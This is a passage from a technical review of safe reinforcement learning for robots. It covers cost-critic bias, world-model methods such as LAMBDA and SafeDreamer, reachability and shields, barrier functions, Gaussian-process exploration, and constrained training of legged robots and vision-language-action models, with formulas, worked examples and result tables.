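Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, found that limiting how the agent explored clearly reduced the costs incurred during training in speed-limit tasks, where costs are frequent. It made little difference in navigation tasks with scattered obstacles, where costs are rare. In those tasks, the critic underestimated costs early in training, and both training and test costs went over the limit. Li and colleagues conclude that this bias is the main bottleneck when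 costs are rare. They suggest training the critic more often on the most informative stored steps, but have not yet tested this.

States outside the training data cause another problem. If a robot has never driven down a ramp, it has no data to correct a wrong prediction that the ramp is safe. An agent that is still collecting data may discover the mistake by trying the ramp, but an offline agent, which learns only from a fixed dataset, can't correct it before release.

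*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025), a paper on offline learning, trains the critic to predict an average cost above a chosen threshold for state-action pairs that are unsafe or unfamiliar. This keeps the policy away from them, but it also rules out unfamiliar actions that are safe.

### When several critics have to be right

If ten costs each have a critic that is right about an action 95% of the time, and the critics' errors are independent, all ten are right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Each critic would have to be right roughly 99.5% of the time for all ten to be right 95% of the time.

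The critics' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because the critics learn from the same data. If each of ten critics is right 95% of the time, all ten are right 95% of the time if they always fail together, but only 50% of the time if no two ever do. Many critics will often misjudge the same unfamiliar state. This overlap raises the share of actions that all ten judge correctly, but it also means that several limits can be exceeded at once.

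These figures are for an action chosen without regard to its predicted costs. A trained policy favours actions with high reward and low predicted costs, so the actions it chooses are more likely than average to have an underestimated cost.

### Correcting the critic

Wu and colleagues train several cost critics from different starting parameters. Where they have plenty of data they should agree, and where data are scarce they tend to differ. The algorithm then replaces the predicted cost with

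average prediction + k × standard deviation of the predictions

If four critics predict 18, 20, 22 and 24, the average is 21 and the standard deviation is 2.2. Adding k standard deviations to the average gives 22.1 when k = 0.5, which meets a limit of 25, but 25.5 when k = 2, which exceeds it.

Extra caution reduces reward because it excludes some safe policies. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses the same kind of upper estimate for offline learning and accepts this narrower choice of policies in exchange for safety. Wu and colleagues reduce the loss of reward by adding a penalty on the squared violation, which keeps the policy from swinging back and forth. The agent then collects more data near its current policy, so the critics' estimates differ less there and the extra caution shrinks.

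CAL, the method from Wu and colleagues, reached about the same reward and cost as leading on-policy methods in far fewer steps. Without the extra caution (k = 0), it never settled on a policy within the cost limit on two of the navigation tasks. On one of those tasks, even the cautious estimate was not above the true cost early in training. Wu and colleagues attribute this to costs being rare. If the training data contains almost no collisions, all the critics can make similar predictions that are too low.

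CAL was also tested on a real advertising platform, where an automated policy bids for 47,244 advertisers, each with a target return. The policy changed only once a week. In the fourth week, CAL missed the targets 17.3% of the time, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for four other methods, and brought in more than twice the payments of the next-best method. A 17% failure rate would still be unacceptable for most physical hazards.

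Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, also train a critic to overestimate danger. They prove an upper bound on the probability of catastrophic failure at every training iteration, and show that a tighter bound slows the policy's improvement.

Gao and colleagues make their method, MICE, cautious only near known dangers. It stores the unsafe states that the previous policy visited and adds an extra cost to new states that resemble them. The similarity between two states is

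0.001 / (distance² + 0.001)

The similarity between two states equals 1 if they are identical, 0.5 when the squared distance between them is 0.001, and 0.09 when it is 0.01. The extra cost is the square root of the summed similarities to the ten nearest stored states. Its weight rises if the critic has been underestimating and falls if it has been overestimating.

On navigation and speed-limit tasks, MICE reduced violations while earning about as much reward as other methods, and its critic's bias approached zero. Replacing the extra cost with a constant lowered the reward. A constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3, so raising every prediction by a constant is a poor substitute.

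The proof that MICE's critic converges to the right values assumes a finite number of states, a table with one entry for each state and action, and infinitely many visits to every entry. It therefore doesn't cover the neural networks in the experiments.

### Learning from camera images

Using a camera increases the observation from the 60 sensor readings of Safety Gym's Point robot to 12,288 numbers for a 64 × 64 colour image. The camera also shows only what is in front of the robot, so the image can leave out a vase that the robot has just passed but might still hit.

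Many image-based methods use a world model, a learned simulator that compresses the images seen so far into a shorter list of numbers called the latent state. The model predicts how each action will change that state and what reward and cost will follow. The agent can practise on these predicted sequences instead of acting in the real task.

As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, introduce a method of this kind called LAMBDA. It works in a loop:

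1. The agent acts for an episode and stores the images, actions, rewards and costs.
2. The world model trains on the stored sequences.
3. The algorithm draws five plausible versions of the model, which differ most where data are scarce.
4. Each version imagines what would happen under the current policy, and critics estimate the reward and cost beyond the end of the imagined sequence.
5. The policy trains on the highest of the five reward estimates and the highest of the five cost estimates, with a learned multiplier on cost.

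The high reward estimate encourages exploration, and the high cost estimate guards against model error. If the five versions predict costs of 12, 15, 18, 22 and 30, their average of 19.4 is within a limit of 25, but the highest exceeds it. When As and colleagues used the average instead, the agent was less safe and earned less reward.

LAMBDA trained for 1 or 2 million steps on each of the six tasks that Ray and colleagues recommended for small budgets. The earlier methods in the comparison trained for 10 million steps, or 100 million on the Doggo task. Only LAMBDA's final policy met the limit on all six tasks, including the Doggo task, where earlier constrained methods had failed. LAMBDA didn't learn to push a box to its target, and As and colleagues attribute this to how little of that task the camera shows.

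Saving real steps takes a lot of computation. Point could collect a million steps in about half an hour, but training on them took about 18 hours on one graphics card. For every episode of 1,000 real steps, the policy and critics trained on 12 million imagined steps.

### Planning inside the world model

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji et al., 2023) combines a newer world model with several ways of choosing actions. One version plans before every step. It simulates many action sequences and scales up each one's simulated cost to estimate the cost of a whole episode. For example, a predicted cost of 0.3 over 15 steps becomes 20 over 1,000 steps. If enough sequences meet the cost limit, the planner selects the ones with the highest reward from among them. Otherwise, it selects the sequences with the lowest cost. It repeats this several times, sampling new sequences close to the best ones so far, and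 then carries out only the first action.

This estimate doesn't need a cost critic, so critic errors can't affect it, but it ignores any danger beyond the imagined steps. A second version adds a cost critic and a multiplier to the planner. A third version runs faster because it trains an ordinary policy on imagined sequences of 15 steps.

The best version depended on the task. Among moving obstacles, planning at every step earned more reward than the trained policy. In the box-pushing task, the trained policy learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box and push it quickly, a trick the planners had difficulty finding.

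On five camera tasks with 2 million steps each, the policy trained by Huang and colleagues earned about as much reward as LAMBDA and had 94.3% less cost. Part of this difference may come from a stricter target. Huang and colleagues aimed for almost no cost, while LAMBDA's original experiments allowed a cost of 25, and an agent has no reason to stay far below its limit. Huang and colleagues restricted their method to one constraint. The LAMBDA experiments by As and colleagues also used only one, although their equations allow more.

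### How model error becomes a safety error

A world model usually learns partly by reconstructing images. A vase that covers 6 × 6 pixels takes up less than 1% of a 64 × 64 image, so the model can leave it out and still reconstruct the image well. If it does, the robot in the imagined sequences drives through the vase's location at no cost. The cost critic learns from the same sequences, so it also predicts no cost there, and the real robot hits the vase.

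Errors also build up. If a model has a 98% chance of keeping track of an obstacle at each imagined step, it will lose the obstacle in about a quarter of 15-step sequences. As and colleagues warn that a policy can exploit such inaccuracies, much as it exploits a critic's underestimates. Comparing several models helps only if at least one still tracks the obstacle.

Huang and colleagues report that an earlier image-based method, Safe SLAC, could not reduce cost below a certain level, and they attribute this to its inaccurate world model. In tests of their own method, the size of the latent state and the reconstruction of images both had a large effect on how far cost fell. This suggests that the model can lose details needed for safety when it compresses an image.

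Safety-aware representation learning is meant to preserve those details. SafeDreamer trains its latent state to predict costs as well as images and rewards, so omitting a vase from that state increases the training error even if the vase is tiny. *VLM-SAFE* (2025), a method for driving from bird's-eye-view images, adds a separate prediction of whether a situation is safe. It trains its world model on recorded data, so the car doesn't have to collect dangerous examples while learning.

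*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the idea to vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions. Its world model predicts future video, and a small additional network predicts the probability of contact at each step of a proposed movement. On a real robot arm, it had the highest average success and safe-success rates across five tasks.

These systems change several parts at once, so their overall results don't show how much the safety prediction improves the representation. Rare costs also weaken this approach. If only one step in 10,000 has a cost, the cost prediction contributes little to training unless the designer gives those steps extra weight.

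### Fewer steps or fewer violations?

Learning from fewer steps can reduce total harm without making each step safer. LAMBDA's cost per training step was similar to that of the earlier methods, but it took between a fifth and a fiftieth as many steps, so its total cost during training was lower by roughly the same factor. MICE, by contrast, trained for 10 million steps, like the methods it was compared with, but had fewer violations during training.

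Li and colleagues designed their method, COX-Q, to do both. It reuses old data, and in the speed-limit and driving tasks its critics discard their lowest cost predictions to counter underestimation. It also limits how far exploration can depart from the current policy when the departure would raise the predicted cost. The table totals their results for three driving tasks with heavy traffic, after 512,000 training steps per task. An unsafe event is a collision or leaving the road.

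| Method | Collisions in 6,000 test episodes | Test episodes that ran out of time | Unsafe events in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID Lagrangian, on-policy | 709 | 0 | 14,179 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 282 | 2 | 5,290 |
| CAL | 245 | 19 | 3,958 |
| ORAC, with optimistic exploration | 143 | 985 | 10,641 |
| COX-Q | 132 | 5 | 4,582 |

Li and colleagues' method had the fewest test collisions, but CAL was safer during training. ORAC was almost as safe as COX-Q in tests, but it had more than twice as many unsafe events in training and often failed to finish its journey. The differences between the best methods are uncertain because each method was trained only once per task.

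Even COX-Q exceeded its cost limit. At the intersection, its best task, it collided 12 times and left the road twice in 2,000 episodes. Each event cost 10, so the average cost was 0.07 per episode before discounting, against a limit of 0.01. That limit allows about one event in 1,000 episodes, so checking reliably whether a policy meets it would take many thousands of episodes.

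## Why do methods that check every action stop at a few dimensions?

Some methods check each action before the robot carries it out and block any that would lead to a state where failure can no longer be avoided. Unlike a limit on average cost, this can guarantee safety at every step, but someone first has to work out which states make failure unavoidable. The exact calculation covers every combination of position, speed and other state variables, so it becomes impractical beyond about five variables. Neural networks and random sampling extend it to larger systems, but the guarantee then usually becomes statistical or disappears.

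### Which states can still avoid failure?

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control engineering, starts with a safety margin ℓ(s), such as the distance to the nearest wall. The margin is positive in acceptable states and zero or negative in failures. The method then calculates V(s), the smallest margin that will occur from state s onwards if the controller acts as well as possible and disturbances, such as wind, are as harmful as their limits allow. If V(s) is positive, the controller can avoid failure under any disturbance within those limits.

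Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, write the calculation in discrete steps, working backwards from a final step K:

V_K(s) = ℓ(s)

V_k(s) = min( ℓ(s), max_u min_d V_{k+1}(f(s, u, d)) )

Here f(s, u, d) is the state that follows s after action u and disturbance d. A state's value is the smaller of its own margin and the value of the next state under the best action and the worst disturbance.

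Suppose a car is driving towards a wall. Its state is its distance from the wall in cells and its speed in cells per step, from 0 to 3. At each step, it moves forward by its speed and then changes its speed by at most 1. The margin is the distance, so reaching the wall counts as failure. The table shows the shortest distance from which the car can avoid the wall when the calculation covers a given number of future steps.

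| Speed | 0 steps | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

Each column uses the one before it. At speed 3 and distance 6, braking takes the car to speed 2 and distance 3, which the "1 step" column lists as just far enough for one more step. Distance 6 is therefore safe for two steps. It isn't safe for three, because the "2 steps" column requires a distance of 4 at speed 2. The last two columns are the same, so looking further ahead changes nothing and the calculation is finished.

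A safety filter can now check any action a learning agent proposes. At speed 2 and distance 7, the car will move to distance 5. Accelerating to speed 3 would require a distance of at least 7 there, so the filter blocks it. Staying at speed 2 requires a distance of only 4, so the agent may coast or brake. If a gust could push the moving car one extra cell closer at every step, the safe distance at speed 3 would rise from 7 to 10.

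### How memory grows with each variable

The car's grid is tiny. With 100 grid points for each state variable and 8 bytes for each value, the memory grows as follows.

| State variables | Cells | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 80 kilobytes |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 8 megabytes |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 80 gigabytes |
| 6 | 10¹² | 8 terabytes |
| 12 | 10²⁴ | 8 trillion terabytes |

These methods update every cell of a grid in every round. With 100 cells per variable, each new variable multiplies the computing time by 100, so faster computers have barely raised the number of variables the methods can handle. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) puts the practical limit at about five dimensions. A simple model of a drone has 12, with three each for position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation.

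A coarser grid helps only a little. With 10 points per variable, the drone's grid still needs 8 terabytes, and each cell in a 10-metre room is about a metre wide. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) describes attempts to handle seven variables with very coarse grids, but numerical errors accumulated quickly. Some other reachability methods scale much better, but *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability* (2018) notes that they require linear or affine dynamics, which rules out many robots.

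### Several hazards at once

Adding hazards increases the computation much less than adding state variables does. If each hazard i has its own margin ℓ_i, the calculation can use the smallest margin, ℓ(s) = min_i ℓ_i(s), so ten kinds of fixed obstacle need no more cells than one. Moving obstacles do need more cells, because their positions are also state variables.

Calculating a safe set for each hazard separately and keeping only the states that appear in all of them saves memory, but it can mark unsafe states as safe. In an example from Bansal and Tomlin, one aircraft chases two others, and no two of the three may come too close together. Each pair can be analysed with three variables, but the full problem has nine. An aircraft may be able to escape the pursuer when the two are alone, but the escape route may lead it into the third aircraft. In simulation, the pursuer forced a collision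 from a starting point that the pairwise calculation had marked as safe.

Chen and Tomlin prove that a large problem can be rebuilt exactly from smaller ones if its parts are decoupled, meaning they move independently. The joints of a walking robot don't move independently, so this result doesn't apply to them.

### Shields built from a finite model

A shield applies the same backward reasoning to a model with a finite number of states and random transitions. For each state in a chosen set, it calculates the highest probability of staying inside the set for N steps. It removes the states where that probability is below 1 − ε and repeats this with the smaller set until there are no more states to remove. The agent may then take only actions that keep it in the remaining set with high enough probability.

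The number of states limits this method just as it limits a grid. Five robots that can each stand on any of 100 floor squares have 10¹⁰ possible combinations of positions, and including their speeds or loads in the model adds more states.

In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) build a shield without knowing the transition probabilities. They assume a linear MDP with known features and estimate the rest from data. As a precaution, they lower each estimated probability of staying safe, and lower it more when less data supports it.

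One test of the shield used a version of MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The state has two variables and was divided into a grid of 200 × 30 points. Without the shield, 9 of 30 training runs were free of violations, while with it all 30 were, for both learning algorithms tested. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 with one algorithm and fell from 23 to 20 with the other, probably because the shield kept the car from gaining some of the speed it needed.

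The formal guarantee covers less than these results suggest. It requires data that wasn't used to choose the set, and it doesn't cover repeated updates that reuse old data. The proof also subtracts an allowance for states between grid points. This allowance grows with the number of features and how sharply they vary. With the 108 features and the grid in this test, it is well above 1, so no state could qualify. The test is evidence that the shield works on this problem, but it doesn't certify the shield's safety.

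A guarantee for each step also implies a weaker guarantee over many steps. If the probability of staying in the safe set is at least 99.9% at each step, the guaranteed probability of staying there for 1,000 steps is only about 37%.

### Allowing a set chance of failure

Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* that a controller can exploit a joint chance constraint, which limits the probability that an episode fails. If a delivery robot has to succeed in 60% of episodes and moving uses energy, the policy that uses the least energy may be to stay near the start in the other 40%. In one of their tests, the standard controller used an average of 0.68 units of energy in failed runs and 16.23 in successful ones.

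Their method counts only the energy used in successful runs, which removes the incentive to give up. In the same test, it reduced the average energy of those runs to 14.31. But it must track the energy the robot has used so far, which adds a variable to the state. The two position variables need 50 × 50 cells, and the energy count multiplies this by 225, to 562,500. A second running total of the same size would raise the number to about 127 million. On a grid, limits on several totals therefore require far more cells than several state-wise constraints, which can share one margin.

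Schmid and colleagues bound how much safety the grid approximation can lose:

steps × sharpness of the transition probabilities × area × cell width

The bound on how far the probability can fall is useful in principle, because a designer can tighten the constraint by that amount. But with the noise, area and 15 steps used in the paper's test, the bound is roughly 10,000, which is uninformative because a probability can't fall by more than 1. The cells would have to be about 100,000 times narrower to bring the bound down to 0.1. The evidence that the policies meet the limit comes from 1,000 simulated runs of each.

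Reinforcement learning needs no grid, but in the same study it took 91 to 132 minutes, while the grid method took under two minutes for each penalty weight. It also found worse solutions in three of four layouts, and in one layout it never found a shortcut through a gap. It would have an advantage only in problems with too many variables for a grid.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the table of values with a formula h(s) that is positive in a safe region. At each step, the controller must choose an action whose next state s' satisfies

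h(s') ≥ (1 − α) h(s)

where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, h can fall by at most 10% per step, so it never drops below zero. Checking an action requires only a few evaluations of the formula, even if the state has many variables.

The hard part is finding a formula for which a permitted action always exists. In the earlier braking example, the car is 30 metres from an obstacle and needs 40 to stop, so the distance to the obstacle is positive even though the state is unsafe. Subtracting the stopping distance, v²/10 for that car, gives −10, which correctly marks the state as unsafe. A drone or a legged robot rarely has such a simple formula. Bansal and Tomlin note that finding a suitable function is especially difficult when the controls have limits, as real motors do.

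The search is harder when there are several constraints. Suppose a car is driving between two others. The barrier function for the car in front may require braking of at least 4 m/s², while the one for the car behind allows at most 3 m/s². The car can meet either requirement alone, but no action satisfies both. The designer needs a function that accounts for both cars together, for much the same reason that the pairwise calculation failed for the aircraft. The reachability value V is one such function, but calculating it exactly requires the grid again.

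### Exploring with a Gaussian process

Reachability analysis and barrier functions usually need a model of how the robot moves. Safe exploration with a Gaussian process learns that model from data. A Gaussian process predicts the next state with an uncertainty that is small near past observations and larger further away. A kernel function determines how much an observation at one point affects the prediction at another.

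Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw many possible models of the robot from a Gaussian process and look for a policy that meets a slightly tightened cost limit in all of them. As data arrive, they adjust the models to fit. If enough models are drawn, at least one is probably very close to the truth, so a policy that is safe in all of them is also safe on the real robot. The number of models that is enough for confidence 1 − δ is

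M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ)))

where n is the number of state variables and B limits how far the true dynamics can differ from the initial guess. The term φ grows as the required match becomes closer. The table uses δ = 0.05, B = 2 and φ = 1.

| State variables | Models needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,200 |
| 6 | 200 million |
| 12 | 10¹⁶ |

The number of models the proof needs grows exponentially, as the grid does. A value of 1 for φ is also generous. For episodes of 100 steps with costs up to 1, noise of 0.1 and four variables, tightening the cost limit by only 1 requires a model within 0.000005 of the truth everywhere. Vignola and colleagues find that far fewer models work in practice, but the proof doesn't cover those smaller numbers.

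The amount of data also limits these methods. A standard Gaussian process compares every stored transition with every other, so a million transitions require 10¹² comparisons, as many as the six-dimensional grid has cells. The guarantee also assumes that the designer knows the right kernel and the bound B, and can start from a policy that is safe under every model the kernel and bound allow. A kernel suited to smooth motion may be wrong for a foot that suddenly hits the ground.

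If these assumptions hold, then with high probability the expected cost stays within its limit in every training episode. This is stronger than the usual guarantee, which covers only the final policy, but it still limits only the average cost. Vignola and colleagues leave state-wise safety for future work.

The method stayed within its limit throughout training on two small simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, when it used Gaussian processes. The researchers replaced the Gaussian process with a group of neural networks, which the proof does not cover, for a real remote-controlled car with 45 input readings, and started from recorded driving data. The car improved on its initial policy and stayed safe in three training runs, while a version that used only the average prediction had higher costs.

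### Replacing the grid with a neural network

DeepReach stores V in a neural network with under a million parameters, while a 10-variable grid would need 10²⁰ cells. Bansal and Tomlin train the network at randomly chosen states and times to satisfy a continuous-time version of the backward equation, so they don't need to know the correct values of V. Training starts at the final time, where V equals the margin, and gradually moves to earlier times.

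On a three-variable collision problem with a known solution, the network misclassified 0.43% of the state space. The largest test, in which two cars pass a stranded vehicle, had 10 variables. Training took 16 hours for three variables and 25 hours for ten, a far smaller increase than on a grid. But Bansal and Tomlin don't expect to escape exponential growth in general. They suspect that these problems have a simpler structure, and they acknowledge that prediction errors make theoretical guarantees difficult.

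A small error rate can matter a great deal, because a policy that seeks reward often operates near the edge of the safe set, where errors are most likely. *ConDR* (2026) therefore trains the network to err toward marking states as unsafe, which causes more false alarms.

Reinforcement learning can also estimate the set of states that are still safe. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes how researchers extended reachability to high-dimensional states by using reinforcement learning to learn a discounted version of V. The multiplier network of Ma and colleagues indicates the same set more roughly. These learned sets can be badly wrong. When Feng and colleagues trained such a method to fly a simulated 13-variable drone through a gate, it labelled 68% of states as safe, but its policy failed from every sampled start.

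One method trains backwards through time, a few steps at once, and fixes each group of steps before moving to the next. To choose an action, it compares the values from setting each control to its minimum and maximum. This makes training more stable, but it gives only approximate answers when the best action lies between the extremes.

For the drone, the certified safe set covers 3.65% of all states. Failure is unavoidable from most of the others because gravity soon makes the drone break its speed limit. The certificate bounds the share of states in the set that lead to failure at 1%, with a 1 in 10 billion chance that this bound is wrong. For a fixed set, about 2,300 random starts without a failure would be enough to establish this bound, whether the state has 3 variables or 80. However, the 1% could include the states that a trained policy visits most.

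In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) start with a cautious certificate of this kind, then recheck the area around the robot as it moves, to recover safe states that the certificate excluded. This raised success rates in simulated drone races.

Feng and colleagues also tested a network on a system with 80 variables. The network wrongly marked about 2% of the states that can't reach the goal as able to reach it. The researchers knew the right answer because this system splits into simple parts, so the result is weak evidence for how the method would perform on an 80-variable robot. Their most practical result is a filter for a racing car that uses a 128 × 128 overhead image. In simulation, about half of the trials without the filter ended in a collision, and none did with it. A physical model car then completed 10 laps without a collision using the filter, but had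 three collisions in the first lap without it. The physical car relied on a map of the track and an external motion-capture system that located the car.

### What remains of the guarantee

| Method | Largest system tested | Guarantee kept | Guarantee lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability on a fine grid | about 5 variables | safety at every step against any modelled disturbance, apart from grid error | none within the model |
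| Shield for a linear MDP | 2 variables, 6,000 grid points | high probability of staying safe, if fresh data confirm the set | safety during repeated updates with reused data |
| Joint chance constraint on a grid | 2 variables and a running cost | a limit on the chance of failure, less the grid error | a useful bound on that error in the test |
| Gaussian-process sampling | pendulum and cart-pole | average cost within its limit in each training episode | safety at every step |
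| The same method with neural networks | real car, 45 readings | none proved | the limit on average cost |
| DeepReach | 10 variables | none proved | safety at every step |
| Backward training with sampled checks | 13-variable drone | at most 1% of states in the set fail | safety from every state in the set |
| The same method with images | real car, 16,384 pixels | none proved | the certified failure rate |

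Even the exact calculation protects a robot only from disturbances that the model includes. If the designer allows for gusts of 5 m/s and a gust reaches 8 m/s, the guarantee no longer applies. Allowing for stronger gusts makes the safe set smaller and may leave the robot unable to do its job. Methods that limit average cost don't need such a model and have trained simulated humanoids, but they usually exceed their limits while learning and permit occasional accidents afterwards.

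A designer can sometimes check only the variables that determine whether the robot can stop, and let a learned policy control the joints. For a walking robot, these variables might be its position and velocity on the floor, which are four numbers and need about 800 megabytes of memory. The guarantee holds only if the legs can always brake as hard as the four-variable model assumes, so it would fail if the robot stumbled.

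## How far have constrained methods been scaled on robots and groups of agents?

Researchers have trained walking robots under more than 60 limits at once and, separately, coordinated 1,000 agents under one shared limit. Each robot learned alone in a simulator, and the 1,000 agents could not affect one another's surroundings.

### Walking robots with eleven limits

Engineers usually train a walking robot with a long reward formula. The formula rewards the robot for following speed commands and penalises slipping, overloading a motor and so on, often with ten or more terms. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) report in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* that finding the right weights can take months. They kept three reward terms and turned the other requirements into 11 constraints.

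Six constraints limit how often something undesirable happens:

- a joint's angle, speed or torque leaves its range (three separate constraints)
- a part other than the feet touches the ground
- the body is too low or tilts too far
- the feet depart from the intended gait

The other five limit averages, such as how fast the feet slip and how unevenly the robot uses its left and right sides.

The algorithm is a barrier method, which normally needs a starting policy that meets every limit. An untrained robot falls over, so Kim and colleagues give each cost a temporary limit just above its current value:

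temporary limit = max( d, current cost + αd )

Here d is the real limit and α is a small constant. Suppose a robot's body is allowed to touch the ground on 2.5% of steps, α is 0.02, and before training the body touches the ground on 40% of steps. The temporary limit is then 40.05%. A barrier is very steep this close to its limit, so the next update pushes the cost down. If the cost falls to 35%, the temporary limit becomes 35.05%, and so on until the real limit applies. The algorithm can lower all the costs together this way instead of repairing them one at a time.

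The push has to be strong enough to keep the robot within its limit. Making α or the barrier's constant t ten times larger weakens the push about tenfold. In both tests, the robot finished training with too much unwanted body movement, at 0.44 and 0.45 against a limit of 0.35.

Extra constraints added little computation. A single network with one output per cost replaced ten cost critics. It used a tenth of the parameters and less than half the time, with similar prediction errors. The time per update hardly changed as the number of constraints grew, whereas CPO's increased proportionally.

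Controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, weighing 11 to 135 kg, met all 11 limits in simulation after 1.6 billion steps per robot. The researchers then tested two of the four-legged robots on stairs, slippery slopes and loose planks. They recorded one of them, Raibo, walking outdoors for about 25 minutes. They could check three limits directly from its sensors, on joint angle, speed and torque, and the costs were 0.007, 0.001 and 0.002, each against a limit of 0.025.

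Those limits are looser than they look, because the cost is the share of joints outside their range. With 12 joints, a limit of 0.025 lets one joint be out of range 30% of the time. The measured 0.007 for joint angles could mean some joint was out of range on as many as 8% of steps. The real robots also ran a second network, trained to imitate the constrained one using only the robot's own sensors. The constraints affected that network only indirectly, so the outdoor data are better evidence of its safety than the simulated results.

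Kim and colleagues also compared limits with penalty weights on a simple walking task. Fixing body contact, slipping and the wrong gait took nine rounds of adjusting weights, but only three of adding limits. One penalty strong enough to stop the slipping cut the reward for speed from 0.96 to 0.78. This is a single exercise by the method's inventors, but it shows the same tuning problem as the earlier examples.

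### More than sixty limits without cost critics

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, use a simpler method, Constraints as Terminations. When the robot breaks a limit, the algorithm reduces the reward for that step and all later ones, as if the episode might have ended there. The reduction is

δ = max over i of p_i × min( 1, violation_i / recent maximum_i )

The recent maximum is a moving average of the largest violation of constraint i in each batch of data, and p_i sets the largest possible reduction. Suppose a motor may apply 3 newton-metres of torque but applies 3.6, the recent maximum violation is 1.2, and p_i is 0.25. Then δ = 0.25 × 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.125, so this reward and all later ones count for 87.5% of their value. After ten such steps in a row, rewards count for only 26% of their value. The robot keeps moving, so it can still learn how to recover. Rewards must not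 be negative, because the robot could then benefit from violating constraints to shrink them.

The formula uses the largest reduction, not their sum, so ten simultaneous violations incur no more penalty than the worst one alone. This avoids the overlapping penalties that can overwhelm a Lagrangian method. However, reducing a smaller violation has no immediate benefit while a larger one determines δ.

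The four-legged robot Solo-12 has more than 60 constraint terms. Of these, 48 come from four limits at each of its 12 joints, on torque, speed, acceleration and the rate of change of commands. Many of these overlap, since a sudden large torque usually causes a large acceleration. The number of terms therefore overstates how many different requirements the robot has to balance.

The method needs no multipliers or cost critics, but the designer can't directly set a cost limit. The designer instead chooses p_i, which, like a penalty weight, doesn't specify how often violations will occur. It is 1 for body and knee collisions and hard foot impacts, and rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for the other constraints.

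On flat ground in simulation, the method earned a reward of 683 and exceeded a torque limit 0.5% of the time. The baseline, a penalty method called N-P3O, earned 593 and exceeded a limit 8% of the time. Enforcing the limits strictly, by setting every p_i to 1, earned no reward. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that this fails because an untrained robot always breaks some limit, so it never receives a useful signal.

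They then tested three versions on the real robot, giving each 160 attempts to cross stairs, a slope or a platform about as high as the robot's body.

| Version | Successful attempts | Time with a torque above its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Following speed commands earns reward | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| Following speed commands is a constraint | 90.6% | 1.7% |
| Style limits apply on all terrain | 34.4% | 3.7% |

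The style limits include keeping the body level, which conflicts with climbing. In the first two versions, the designers resolved this conflict themselves by applying the style limits only on flat ground. The robot also relied on external cameras and a known map of the course to determine the height of the ground.

### Why cheap simulation makes many limits workable

Chane-Sane and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated robots in parallel for 24 steps between updates, so each update used 98,304 new steps. An event that occurs once in 10,000 steps would appear about ten times in each batch, which eases the shortage of rare-cost examples that makes many critics inaccurate. Training on obstacles took about 2 billion steps, equivalent to 15 months of walking at the robot's 50 decisions per second, and ran in ten hours on one graphics card.

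A simulator can compute 60 costs at every step almost as easily as one. It can also measure things that a robot's own sensors may not, such as the exact height of each foot above the ground. So engineers can add limits without collecting more data or fitting new sensors.

Neither study tried to prevent violations during training. Kim and colleagues state that safe exploration is unimportant when training takes place in simulation. If a robot broke a limit on 1% of their 1.6 billion steps, it would do so 16 million times. These results therefore don't show how to train a robot safely in a home or hospital. They also depend on limits that a simulator can model well, such as motor torque. The behaviour of a frightened child is much harder to simulate.

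### Robots guided by images and instructions

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply constrained reinforcement learning to a vision-language-action model. They first define the safety requirements and provoke a wide range of unsafe behaviour, then train the model under constraints based on both. According to a third-party summary, Papernotes' *SafeVLA*, this reduced safety cost by 83.58% and improved task performance by 3.85% on tasks where a mobile robot handles objects. The percentage reduction does not show whether the robot met its safety limits. For example, an average cost of 10 per episode would fall to about 1.6, which could still exceed a limit.

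Several later papers criticise this use of constraints. *VLSA* (2025) argues that this approach treats safety as a soft objective and enforces no explicit rule while the robot acts, and proposes a safety layer that needs no further training. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) objects that a Lagrangian penalty applies everywhere, which can make the robot too cautious even when it is safe.

Tayal and Nambi train a critic to estimate the smallest safety margin ahead, as in reachability analysis. Where the estimated margin is well above zero, the policy trains only on reward. Elsewhere, it trains only to increase the margin. The strength of this safety training rises and falls with the average cost, much like a multiplier, but it doesn't affect states that the critic rates as safe.

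Nobody has to label the danger in each image. An existing vision-language model scores each image on several questions, and a weighted sum of the scores gives its severity. For two navigation tasks, the questions and weights are:

| Question | Weight |
|---|---|
| How close is the nearest obstacle? | 5 |
| Is the robot moving towards an obstacle? | 4 |
| Is the robot touching an obstacle? | 5 |
| How well hidden is the obstacle? | 2 |
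| How little room is there to manoeuvre? | 3 |

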